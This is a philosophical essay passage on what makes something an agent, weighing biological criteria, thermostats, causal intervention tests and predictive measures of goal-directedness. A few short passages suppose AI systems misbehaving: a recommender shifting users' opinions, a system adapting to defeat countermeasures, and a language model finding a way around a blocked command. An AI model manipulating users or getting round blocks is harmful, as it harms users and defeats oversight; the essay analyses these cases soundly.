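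Sims's account of error has a similar gap. He counts a state as inaccurate when it diverges from what actually happens and, more importantly, when it leads to a bad investment. These criteria can conflict. Suppose glucose dips often and seldom runs out, but a cell caught unprepared starves. A cell that prepares at every dip does well, even though most of its "predictions" are false. If accuracy depends on whether the investment was good, those false predictions count as accurate, and Adams will object that Sims has replaced truth with usefulness.

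Kiverstein and Sims reach almost the same line from the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical account of how organisms persist. A sensory state is surprising to the extent that it is improbable for an organism of that kind. They write surprise as

−ln P(s, a | m)

where s stands for sensory states, a for active states and m for the model of its niche that the organism embodies. The organism can't calculate this quantity directly. Free energy is a quantity it can keep down instead, and since free energy is never lower than surprise, keeping it low keeps surprise low too. Allostatic control means selecting the actions that minimise the free energy expected in future, and Kiverstein and Sims make this the mark of the cognitive. Candle flames, tornadoes and laser beams don't meet it, because they do nothing to anticipate a disturbance.

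Anticipation excludes the flame here, which the mathematics of staying in expected states does not do. López-Díaz and Gershenson complained that this mathematics could describe a candle just as well. Since Kiverstein and Sims find allostatic control everywhere in nature, their criterion separates some of an organism's activities from others, not one organism from another. This answers the worry that everything an organism does will count as cognition, but not the worry that every organism will have some. Sims replies that a universal feature isn't empty so long as bacteria and bonobos need different explanations. They do, but the explanations then show how the two differ, and calling both cognitive adds little.

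Requiring anticipation does not exclude machines either. Sims imagines a robot cell that learns correlations in its surroundings and swims away from water too hot for its motors. He excludes it because only some of its parts have anything at stake. The robot could keep itself at the right temperature while running out of power. Damage to a bacterium's flagellar motors, by contrast, threatens the metabolism that every part of the cell depends on. The same condition would exclude the language model, which may plan a repair well ahead. Sims suspects that a robot would need something like metabolism to qualify, but leaves the argument for later work. His reply to the charge that graded agency is too liberal therefore still depends on the life-based criterion.

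### Droplets that follow gradients

Chemistry provides a test for that criterion. In *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer discuss experiments in which Martin Hanczyc and others made oil droplets swim. They put nitrobenzene oil into strongly alkaline water, along with a compound that reacts with water to form oleic acid. The reaction makes the surface tension uneven, which causes a circulating flow inside the droplet. This flow moves the droplet and carries fresh fuel to its surface. Droplets of this general type can follow a gradient of acidity and find the shortest path through a maze. They can also absorb more fuel from the water, and they leave trails of waste that affect where they go next. Hanczyc compares the surface to a sensor and the flow to a motor.

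An observer who didn't know what the droplet was would find it hard to tell from a cell looking for food. Brancazio and Meyer exclude it because its movement doesn't serve any need of its own. The chemical at the end of the maze attracts the droplet but isn't its fuel, so reaching it does nothing to keep the droplet going. They contrast this with the slime mould *Physarum*, which avoids its own slime trails and so doesn't search the same ground twice, but stops avoiding them when no unexplored ground is left. The droplets never disregard their trails in this way.

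Matthew Egbert disagrees about the facts. In the droplets he describes, the reaction runs faster in more alkaline water, and the flow it produces carries the droplet towards it. He thinks this may be a case of a system acting to satisfy its own needs. It isn't obvious that the droplet benefits, though, since a faster reaction presumably uses up its fuel sooner. Brancazio and Meyer answer that the movement comes from chemistry at the surface and that the system as a whole doesn't regulate it. That reply excludes too much, because it would also seem to rule out *E. coli*'s reflex-like response to aspartate.

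A better reason to exclude the droplet is that, unlike the bacterium, it doesn't make the parts it moves with. Its reaction drives the flow, but an experimenter supplied the oil. The biological criterion can therefore exclude the droplet only if it requires agents to produce their own parts, and not just to follow gradients or move in ways that happen to help them.

Droplets are harder for Fulda to exclude, because he separates agency from cognition and so can't rule them out for lacking cognition. Brancazio and Meyer concede that droplets might be agents if the two are separate and a system can satisfy its needs by accident. To exclude them, Fulda has to say that agency itself requires a system's movement to benefit it regularly and not by accident, and then explain what makes the benefit non-accidental.

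The droplets are useful even if they are not agents. Patrick McGivern argues that if they help as minimal models of cognition, they must be instances of it. Brancazio and Meyer answer that a model can help by showing what a behaviour doesn't require. For example, Randall Beer's simulated agents distinguish circles from diamonds using a small neural network and no internal symbols. Similarly, since a droplet can solve a maze, solving mazes is weak evidence of a mind.

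### Whether anyone can define cognition yet

Adams, Sims and Kiverstein all assume that cognition has a mark, a set of conditions that all and only cognitive things meet. Such a mark is supposed to settle which systems have cognition, which research traditions are worth pursuing, and which disciplines belong to cognitive science. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can currently supply one.

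Everyday usage won't provide a criterion for cognition. Facchin cites a survey in which 44% of Swiss respondents thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they were not. Psychologists' main theories of concepts also imply that ordinary concepts mostly lack necessary conditions. And even a perfect account of what people mean by "cognition" might not be useful in science.

Science doesn't provide a mark of cognition either, because cognitive science has split into rival traditions that imply incompatible marks. Some require internal representations and others deny that there are any. Experiments can't easily decide between the traditions, since they disagree about which findings bear on cognition. Joining all the marks with "or" would avoid the contradiction but settle none of the disputes. Researchers within a single tradition can also disagree about which organisms are cognitive.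 Corcoran and colleagues work with the same free-energy framework as Kiverstein and Sims, yet they reserve cognition for organisms that can make inferences about what *would* happen, and not all organisms can. Facchin also notices that those who speak for microbiology tend to favour liberal marks, while those who speak for robotics tend to favour demanding ones. Roboticists know how much skilled behaviour a very simple machine can produce.

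Facchin's conclusion is about the present state of the science, so it could change. It leaves open whether there is a sharp boundary that nobody has found or no sharp boundary at all. But it weakens Adams's case considerably, because he needs his line to be the one that cognitive science has established. It weakens Kiverstein and Sims's case just as much.

The argument applies fairly well to agency too, since theorists who start from metabolism and theorists who start from behaviour disagree in similar ways about what would count as evidence. Facchin rejects stipulated definitions of cognition because they explain nothing, but this is not a reason to avoid drawing a line for a practical purpose. His argument also does not imply that research must stop. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* points out that the life sciences do well without a single agreed notion of life.

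### What "agent" still tells us

Adams's objection doesn't show that counting bacteria as agents is a mistake, because Adams gives an account of thinking but doesn't argue that agents must think. The complaint that the concept becomes empty is also wrong if the criterion for agency includes self-production, which excludes rocks, flames, thermostats and oil droplets.

The objection does show that we can infer less from calling something an agent once bacteria are included. When we call a person an agent, we expect her to have beliefs about her situation, to be capable of getting it wrong, and to try another way if the first one fails. People usually have all of these traits, so we rarely need to check for each one separately. If *E. coli* is an agent, we may conclude that it maintains itself and that its swimming usually helps, but none of the rest follows. Critics in evolutionary biology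 who say that agency isn't an empirical property claim more than this supports, since we can test whether a cell's swimming feeds its metabolism.

Lee suggests in *What is cognitive about plant cognition* that looking at plants through a cognitive lens may be useful less for deciding whether they are cognitive than for guiding research into particular abilities and their causes. That seems right for agency in bacteria as well. A biologist who wants to predict what a yeast cell will do needs to know which cue it responds to, how early it starts preparing for glucose to run out, and what happens if the cue is misleading. She can find out all of this without deciding whether the cell is an agent.

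## Thermostats and causal tests of agency

A thermostat does nothing to maintain itself, so it fails any criterion based on life. It came to count as an agent through computer science, where the usual definitions are much broader. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition from Russell and Norvig's textbook, that an agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch, so it qualifies.

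Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has a section called *Agents Situated in Environments* that describes agents ranging from a simple thermostat through teams of robots to society itself. On this account a thermostat has preferences, such as keeping the people in a room comfortable, though they come from its designer and it arguably doesn't know it has them. Whether to treat something as having preferences is a modelling choice, so a dog may be "purposive" in one application and not in another. The book groups agents without preferences as "nature". A falling rock could then be an agent too, and calling something an agent would be informative only if we also said whether it was purposive.

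### McCarthy's thermostat and Searle's objection

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats. He held that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. In his view, a thermostat can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. It doesn't believe that it is a thermostat, for example.

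McCarthy didn't think anyone needed to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. He chose the example because we already understand how the device works without the concept of belief. He later wrote that if thermostats were the only machines, we wouldn't bother with the concept, just as we wouldn't bother with sets if every set had one member. Ascribing beliefs becomes useful with complicated programs, and the thermostat is the simplest case. He also preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without first deciding whether a machine has a mind.

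The philosopher John Searle thought the thermostat refuted the whole approach. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. Real beliefs, on his account, can be true or false and can be held firmly or hesitantly. A theory that attributes beliefs in this sense to a thermostat can't explain the difference between things that have minds and things that don't, which was its purpose.

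Searle's objection is strong against anyone who means "belief" literally, but McCarthy can reply that he is only describing the machine's state in a convenient way. The objection is weaker against calling a thermostat an agent. Hardly anyone thinks thermostats have beliefs, but "agent" has many technical uses, and chemists apply it to substances. So a critic can't just assume that thermostats aren't agents, and has to explain what we lose by including them.

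### Definitions with a minimum

Several recent definitions exclude thermostats by setting minimum requirements for agency. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that AI researchers apply the word both to groups of language models that make medical decisions and to systems trained to play hide-and-seek. She proposes that an agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep an updated representation of its surroundings between interactions. A thermostat changes the room but doesn't plan, so it doesn't qualify. Systems that meet the requirements get separate ratings on five dimensions, including autonomy and temporal coherence.

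Bent derives these requirements from themes that recur in earlier definitions, including Russell and Norvig's. That is a reasonable way to standardise vocabulary, which is her only aim. (She avoids the word "agency" and calls her graded property "agenticness".) But a survey of usage doesn't explain why planning should mark the boundary.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires an agent to have perception, intent, appraisal of what matters, constraint and feedback, each at least in part. Its main example is a personal assistant that picks up a warning from work, messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. If the assistant interrupts with the least important one first, it has failed even though it perceived all of them. This is a good reason to want appraisal in an assistant, but it doesn't show that a system needs appraisal to be an agent.

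Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a minimum in how a system processes information. Their first class of systems only scales its input, and their second transforms the input by a fixed rule. In the third class, the rule itself changes:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

I is the input, R is the response, ε is noise, and T is the rule that turns I into R. G updates T after each response. A system must be in the third class to be an agent, but being in that class isn't enough.

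Kagan and colleagues justify excluding thermostats partly by intuition, remarking that most people wouldn't want to call one a true agent. Their classification is also unstable. They put classical on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, though these are two names for much the same device. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it, belongs to the second class. It moves into the third if engineers add slow feedback that adjusts its sensitivity. But that feedback follows fixed equations, so if we count the sensitivity as part of the memristor's state, its rule is fixed too and it drops back into the second class.

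*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* gives the best-motivated minimum for agency. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and be able to reliably choose the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone is deciding whether to walk or take the bus when there is a 0.8 chance of rain. Getting wet is worth −10 to her and the exercise of walking is worth +5. Walking then has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. Thermostats don't meet this minimum because they don't compare the expected utilities of alternative actions.

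The paper requires a model for a reason unrelated to thermostats. It asks whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, so it needs a definition of deliberation. It also cites a 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a system that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. If the proof is right, requiring an agent to be that adaptable also requires it to have a model. The paper allows that other fields may need other concepts of agency, so it excludes thermostats only from the kind of agency it studies.

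### A test by intervention

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test of agency based on adaptation. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

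Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The causal graph is

D → X → U

where D is the mouse's choice, X is the square it ends up in, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). We can change p or q and work out what it should do:

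| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second variable for its mechanism, written with a tilde. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is how slippery the ice is, and Ũ is where the cheese tends to be. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. If its decision rule changes in response, there is an arrow to D̃. The mouse responds to both changes:

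X̃ → D̃ ← Ũ

The next step is to find out why the mouse responds. If the experimenter arranges that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about the ice only because of the cheese. If instead the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops adjusting to where the cheese is. The procedure uses these results to label D as a decision and U as the goal, without assuming at the start that the mouse was an agent.

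Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct graph under certain assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every intervention, though real mice don't. Another rules out separate agents with a shared goal. If a person and a robot assistant want the same thing, the procedure labels them as one agent.

### The heater that cools

Suppose that someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, so it switches the cooler on. This makes the room colder, so the thermostat leaves the cooler on. It fails the test because its rule stays the same even though the effect of its action has reversed.

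If the designers had known about the change, they would have built a thermostat that switches the device on when the room is too warm, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The policy itself generally doesn't, because once frozen it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do.

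The same reasoning extends to the other test systems:

| System | Alone | With the process that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | Fails | Fails |
| Thermostat | Fails | Passes, with its designers |
| *E. coli* swimming towards aspartate | Probably fails | Passes, with natural selection |
| Frozen Go player | Fails | Passes, with its training |
| Language model on a long task | Passes for some changes | Passes, with its training |

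Given the biological definitions, it is surprising that *E. coli* is in much the same position as the thermostat on this test, at least when it follows aspartate. Suppose a chemist supplies a substance that binds to the aspartate receptor but is useless as food. The cell will presumably keep swimming towards it, because nothing in the pathway that Bechtel and Bich describe detects whether the cell can use what it has found. The chemical tags on its receptors adjust how strong a signal must be to trigger a response, but they don't change the response itself. Natural selection might remove the response over many generations.

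The last column is very permissive. A doorstop together with its carpenter would pass, since she would have cut a different wedge for a different door. People pass the test on their own, so testing an artefact together with a person tells us little about the artefact. A training process is more interesting because nobody chooses the individual moves that the Go player learns, and the process itself adapts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems right for the thermostat, but it concerns where to look for an explanation and doesn't make the thermostat an agent.

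### Frozen parameters and behaviour that changes

A language model fixing a bug also has frozen parameters, but it can change what it does during the task. Suppose someone alters its editing command so that it inserts new text above the chosen line instead of below it. If the model reads the file after its first edit, it can detect the mistake and choose a different line next time. Miehling and colleagues, who build on the causal definition, attribute this kind of "contextual" adaptation to language models. They exclude thermostats, which have no model of outcomes and don't adapt.

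They credit language models a little too quickly. They describe the models as adjusting their responses to the conversation, but their own condition requires a system to adapt when the relation between its actions and their outcomes changes. A chatbot that becomes formal when its user does has adjusted to the conversation without learning anything about the effects of its actions. The altered editing command is a better test, though a model might pass it and fail others.

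"Policy" can mean two things here. It can mean the function π in a = π(h), where a is the model's next action and h is the whole record of the task so far. Training fixed π, so the policy in this sense never changes. "Policy" can also mean how the model responds to a given request, which changes once the record contains a failed edit.

The mouse example suggests that the second sense is the relevant one. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about a change through repeated trials and then ask whether its decision rule is different. If we treat each edit as a trial, the language model can learn this way too. We could also describe the mouse by a fixed function from its entire history to its next move, and then its policy wouldn't change either. So if a fixed π disqualifies the model, it also disqualifies the mouse. This argument doesn't apply to the Go player, because it sees only the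 current board and has no record from which to learn that the rules have changed.

Even if frozen policies generally fail the test, it may still cover some systems that safety researchers worry about. Kenton and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which may push users towards extreme views because such views make clicks easier to predict. Everitt and others had proposed in 2021 to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. But engineers commonly fit such a model to past data about users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would differ, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different policy. The system is then adapting to how its recommendations change people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

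Once engineers freeze the trained policy, it fails the test, but it still recommends the same content and can still shift people's opinions. A safety analysis that applied the test only to the frozen policy would miss this influence. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the relevant notion of agency often includes the creation process.

A frozen policy that can't learn from its surroundings lacks one dangerous ability, adapting to countermeasures. If the platform starts showing an opposing article beside each recommendation, the policy won't change its behavior to restore the old effect, whereas a system that adapts within its context might. Failing the test is therefore some evidence that a countermeasure will keep working, but not that the system is harmless.

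### Agency relative to a reference frame

Whether the language model passes depends on what we count as its policy. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every verdict on agency depends on choices like this, which together make up a "reference frame". They begin with four conditions, taken largely from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. On these conditions, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt in pursuit of it.

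Someone has to decide where to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a learning program, we could count the whole neural network as part of the agent or only the last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the best available policy.

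Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that which system is the source of an action depends on the variables in the causal model. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. Another of their examples is a learning program in which one part picks actions and another scores them. A detailed graph represents these parts as two agents with different goals, while a coarser graph represents them as one agent.

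It is too easy to attribute goals to a system. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees might have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises in the mathematics of inferring rewards from behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a system does. We need some further principle to determine which goals are meaningful.

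Whether a policy is adaptive depends on which changes in its output count. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change counts, but not if it must respond differently to the same input.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical. They don't define reference frames mathematically or prove that agency depends on them, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

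Abel and colleagues also change the 2009 definition more than they say. They mention that it combines goals and adaptation in one condition, but the important difference is that it requires a system to generate its own norm, whereas they require only that the system have "some goals or norms". Their example, a thermostat, can meet this weaker condition even though somebody else chose its setpoint. It fails the original condition whichever of its possible goals we pick.

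The 2009 definition also requires a system to draw its own boundary. The stick and the neural network show that some systems have several plausible boundaries, but not that a cell does. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that the cell's membrane and metabolism determine its boundary. They would have more trouble identifying the source of an action, since they admit that a modeller can often choose what to treat as a parameter. So the argument for frame-dependence applies to their definition too, but less completely than to the version under which the thermostat is an agent.

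### Whether a frame makes the verdict arbitrary

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective, not an objective feature of the system. But a property can be relative and still objective. Glucose, for example, is food only for some organisms. Their own classification also depends on how we describe the system, since the adaptive memristor changes class if we count its sensitivity as part of its state.

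Abel and colleagues invite the objection by calling the choice of frame "arbitrary". The choice is arbitrary only if nothing constrains it, and a stated purpose often does. A heating engineer who wants to know whether a thermostat will keep a room warm when someone opens a window should look at how its switching responds to temperature, and in that frame the thermostat adapts. If she wants to know whether she can keep the thermostat after replacing the heater with a cooler, she should look at whether its rule would change. It wouldn't, so in that frame the thermostat doesn't adapt. These verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions, and an experiment can test either one. A frame in which a rock tries to convince people that it is a rock doesn't help answer either question.

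But a purpose doesn't always determine whether a system counts as an agent. Suppose we want to know whether a language model will find a way around a blocked command. One researcher says the model doesn't adapt because its policy is a fixed function of the record, while another says it does because its policy changes as the record grows. They can agree about what the model will do next and still disagree about whether it is an agent. The choice between their frames is arbitrary, but it does no harm as long as people use the prediction and ignore the label.

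The choice of boundary becomes a problem when something depends on whether a system counts as an agent. If a rule applied only to agents, a company could draw the boundary around the frozen parameters, leave out the record and the tools, and truthfully report that nothing inside adapts. Stating the rule's purpose would help, but the rule would also have to specify the boundary and which changes count as adaptation.

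## Predictive payoff as a test of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided disputes over the label "agent" by making prediction the test. Taking his "intentional stance" towards a system means treating it as rational, ascribing to it the beliefs and desires that would make sense in its position, and predicting that it will act on them. In *True believers*, Dennett (1981) held that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

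We can describe anything as having beliefs and desires, so the definition seems far too liberal. Dennett's own example is a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that this description gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the same reasoning to a falling stone. If we suppose that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give us the path directly.

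Thermostats are harder to exclude. Dennett considered them the simplest artefacts that can sustain the intentional stance. The same switch could control the water level in a tank, so very little ties a thermostat's "belief" to temperature. Engineers could give it more ways of detecting whether the people in the room are cold and more ways of warming them. Each addition would tie its states more closely to the room, but Dennett saw no single step at which it would begin to really represent the world.

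### What a perfect physicist would miss

Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human behaviour by calculating the motion of every particle. An Earthling competing with the Martian overhears a phone call in which someone promises to bring a guest home and buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian gets the same result from a vast calculation that has to include the car slowing down at an intersection miles away. To the Martian, the Earthling's success looks like magic. Dennett thinks the Martian has missed a real pattern, since countless other arrangements of particles would also have brought the driver home with the wine.

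Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more economical than listing them item by item. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Some groups of cells persist and move across the grid like objects, and tracking these objects lets us predict the grid with far less information than tracking every cell. Dennett considers beliefs and desires real in the same mild sense, and compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is useful to nobody.

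A description in terms of goals can therefore be useful because it is more accurate than its rivals, or because it is equally accurate and much easier to use. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, so the goal unifies facts that the chemistry leaves separate. On this condition a thermostat doesn't need a goal, because one mechanism explains all its switching. *E. coli* hardly needs one either, at least when it swims, because its receptors all control the motors through the same protein, CheY.

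### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the stance into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually picks the best action for reaching it. Let x be the inputs a system has received and y its outputs. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is an agent is

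P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

M_d is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the candidate devices, weighted by each device's prior. M_g is the same average over candidate goals. Because these are averages, one contrived device or goal that fits the outputs perfectly raises its average only a little.

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

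| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another, if agents can't change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
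| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The gap of nearly 7 for the direct path means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions rarely lead there. But the path with a change of direction is classified as an agent's or a device's depending on whether the model lets an agent change its mind. The test also can't reject both explanations, because it only compares them with each other. Orseau and colleagues give the random path a 92% probability of being a device's, yet guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, better than either explanation.

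They place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because the descriptions "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The frozen Go player is therefore a clear agent by this test, although it failed the causal one.

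### Goals against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, don't ask which of two kinds of description is more probable. They take a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and measure how much better it predicts a system's choices than random choice does. Their score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

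π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function, D is a decision, Pa_D is what the decision depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Each π* is a prediction of how a system pursuing U would behave at some level of competence. It is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so it requires no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and competence. For a single decision, the probability of option d under π* is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, it approaches perfect choice.

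Suppose a mouse can tell which of two squares has cheese and goes to the one with cheese 80% of the time. The best π* also picks that square 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 in natural units, or 0.28 bits. If it always found the cheese, it would score 0.69, or 1 bit.

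The score is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. More strangely, a system that reliably makes an outcome worse scores as high as one that reliably makes it better. For example, the thermostat wired to a cooler makes the wrong choice every time but gets the maximum score when the goal is to keep the room near 20 degrees. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance could fix this.

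They tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a grid beside a cliff while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. Measured against the environment's reward, the agent scored 2.4 when a tenth of its moves were random and 0.20 when half were. They also had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the moves. With the resulting functions, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9, so the goal that best predicted the agent's moves wasn't the one the environment rewarded.

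A second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The best policies for the built-in reward scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The general decline makes sense, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would succeed. The scores for the fitted functions stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better.

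### Which rival to beat

The payoff of a goal depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a thermostat always makes the right choice between on and off for keeping the room at 20 degrees. The goal predicts each choice with probability 1 and random choice predicts it with probability 1/2, so the payoff is log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/2) = 1 bit per decision. But the rule "on below 20 degrees" also predicts every choice with probability 1, so the goal's payoff compared with that rule is 0 bits.

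If a system always finds the single best of 1,000 options, its predictive payoff over random choice is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If 100 of the options were tied for best, we could predict from the goal only that the system would pick one of those 100, and the payoff would fall to about 3.3 bits, much as the scores fell when there were more goal squares.

| System | Rival description | Payoff per decision |
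|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Chooses at random | 1 bit |
| Thermostat | On below 20 degrees | 0 |
| Best of 1,000 options | Chooses at random | About 10 bits |
| Best of 1,000 options | A list of its choice in every situation | 0 |

The list in the last row is as accurate as the goal, but it takes about 10 bits for each situation, or 10 million bits for a million situations, while a goal may need only a sentence. One option for taking length into account, which Orseau and colleagues discuss, is to give a description of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. If one device and one goal both fit perfectly, the odds in favour of the agent are 2^(d − g), where d and g are the lengths in bits of the device and goal descriptions. For the thermostat, the lengths are about equal, so the odds are about even.

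Scoring a goal's predictions against random choice can mislead, because random choice is a weak baseline. The score adds up over decisions, so a thermostat that makes one perfect on-off decision a minute can score 1,440 bits in a day, while one perfect choice among 1,000 options scores about 10. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as an amount of evidence that the system isn't choosing at random. That is reasonable to measure, but we already knew the thermostat wasn't choosing at random. To find out whether we need a goal to predict its behavior, we have to compare the goal's predictions with those of a simple rule.

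For the language model, a good rival explanation might be that it types what programmers usually type next. This would predict many of its steps while it fixes a bug. But if someone has altered the editing command, the habit explanation may predict that the model will carry on as usual, whereas the goal of fixing the bug predicts that it will notice and repair the damage. If the model does so, attributing the goal to it improves our predictions. MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goals over the text it outputs, because any policy that always responds in the same way to the same input looks perfectly directed at its own outputs. It would be better to measure them over an outcome such as whether the program works.

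A system's abilities can also serve as a baseline. Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to measure a language model's abilities in controlled tasks, work out how well it could do if it used them fully, and compare that with how well it does. This separates a model that can't reach a goal from one that doesn't fully use its abilities to pursue it. A comparison with random choice doesn't clearly separate the two.

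### The observer's knowledge and computing power

Ascribing a goal to a thermostat helps a tenant who knows only the number on the dial to predict the heating, but it doesn't help an engineer who knows the wiring. Critics may conclude that agency is a fact about the observer's ignorance. Dennett can reply that the simpler description exists whether or not anyone needs it, which is why his imagined Martian, who predicts human behavior from physics alone, still misses something.

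This reply depends heavily on the observer's computing power, as a calculation by Orseau and colleagues shows. Suppose we count every computable rule as a possible device. One such rule is a program that takes a goal, works out the best action and performs it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by including that program, which has a fixed length. An agent description can therefore be shorter than the best device description by at most that length, however long we watch. For an observer with unlimited computing time, like the Martian, the distinction between agents and devices nearly disappears.

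Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to run. But they don't penalise their model of an agent for the time it spends planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. They propose counting the length of the goal twice to compensate. It's hard to see a reason for this correction except that it prevents unwelcome results.

Still, the observer's choices matter more in some cases than in others. A slightly different language for writing descriptions could make the thermostat's rule a few bits shorter or longer than its goal, which would reverse the verdict. The same change would hardly affect a comparison between "wants to win at Go" and a list of millions of numbers, so observers with realistic limits on computing time should agree about the Go player even if they disagree about the thermostat.

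### Many goals for the same behaviour

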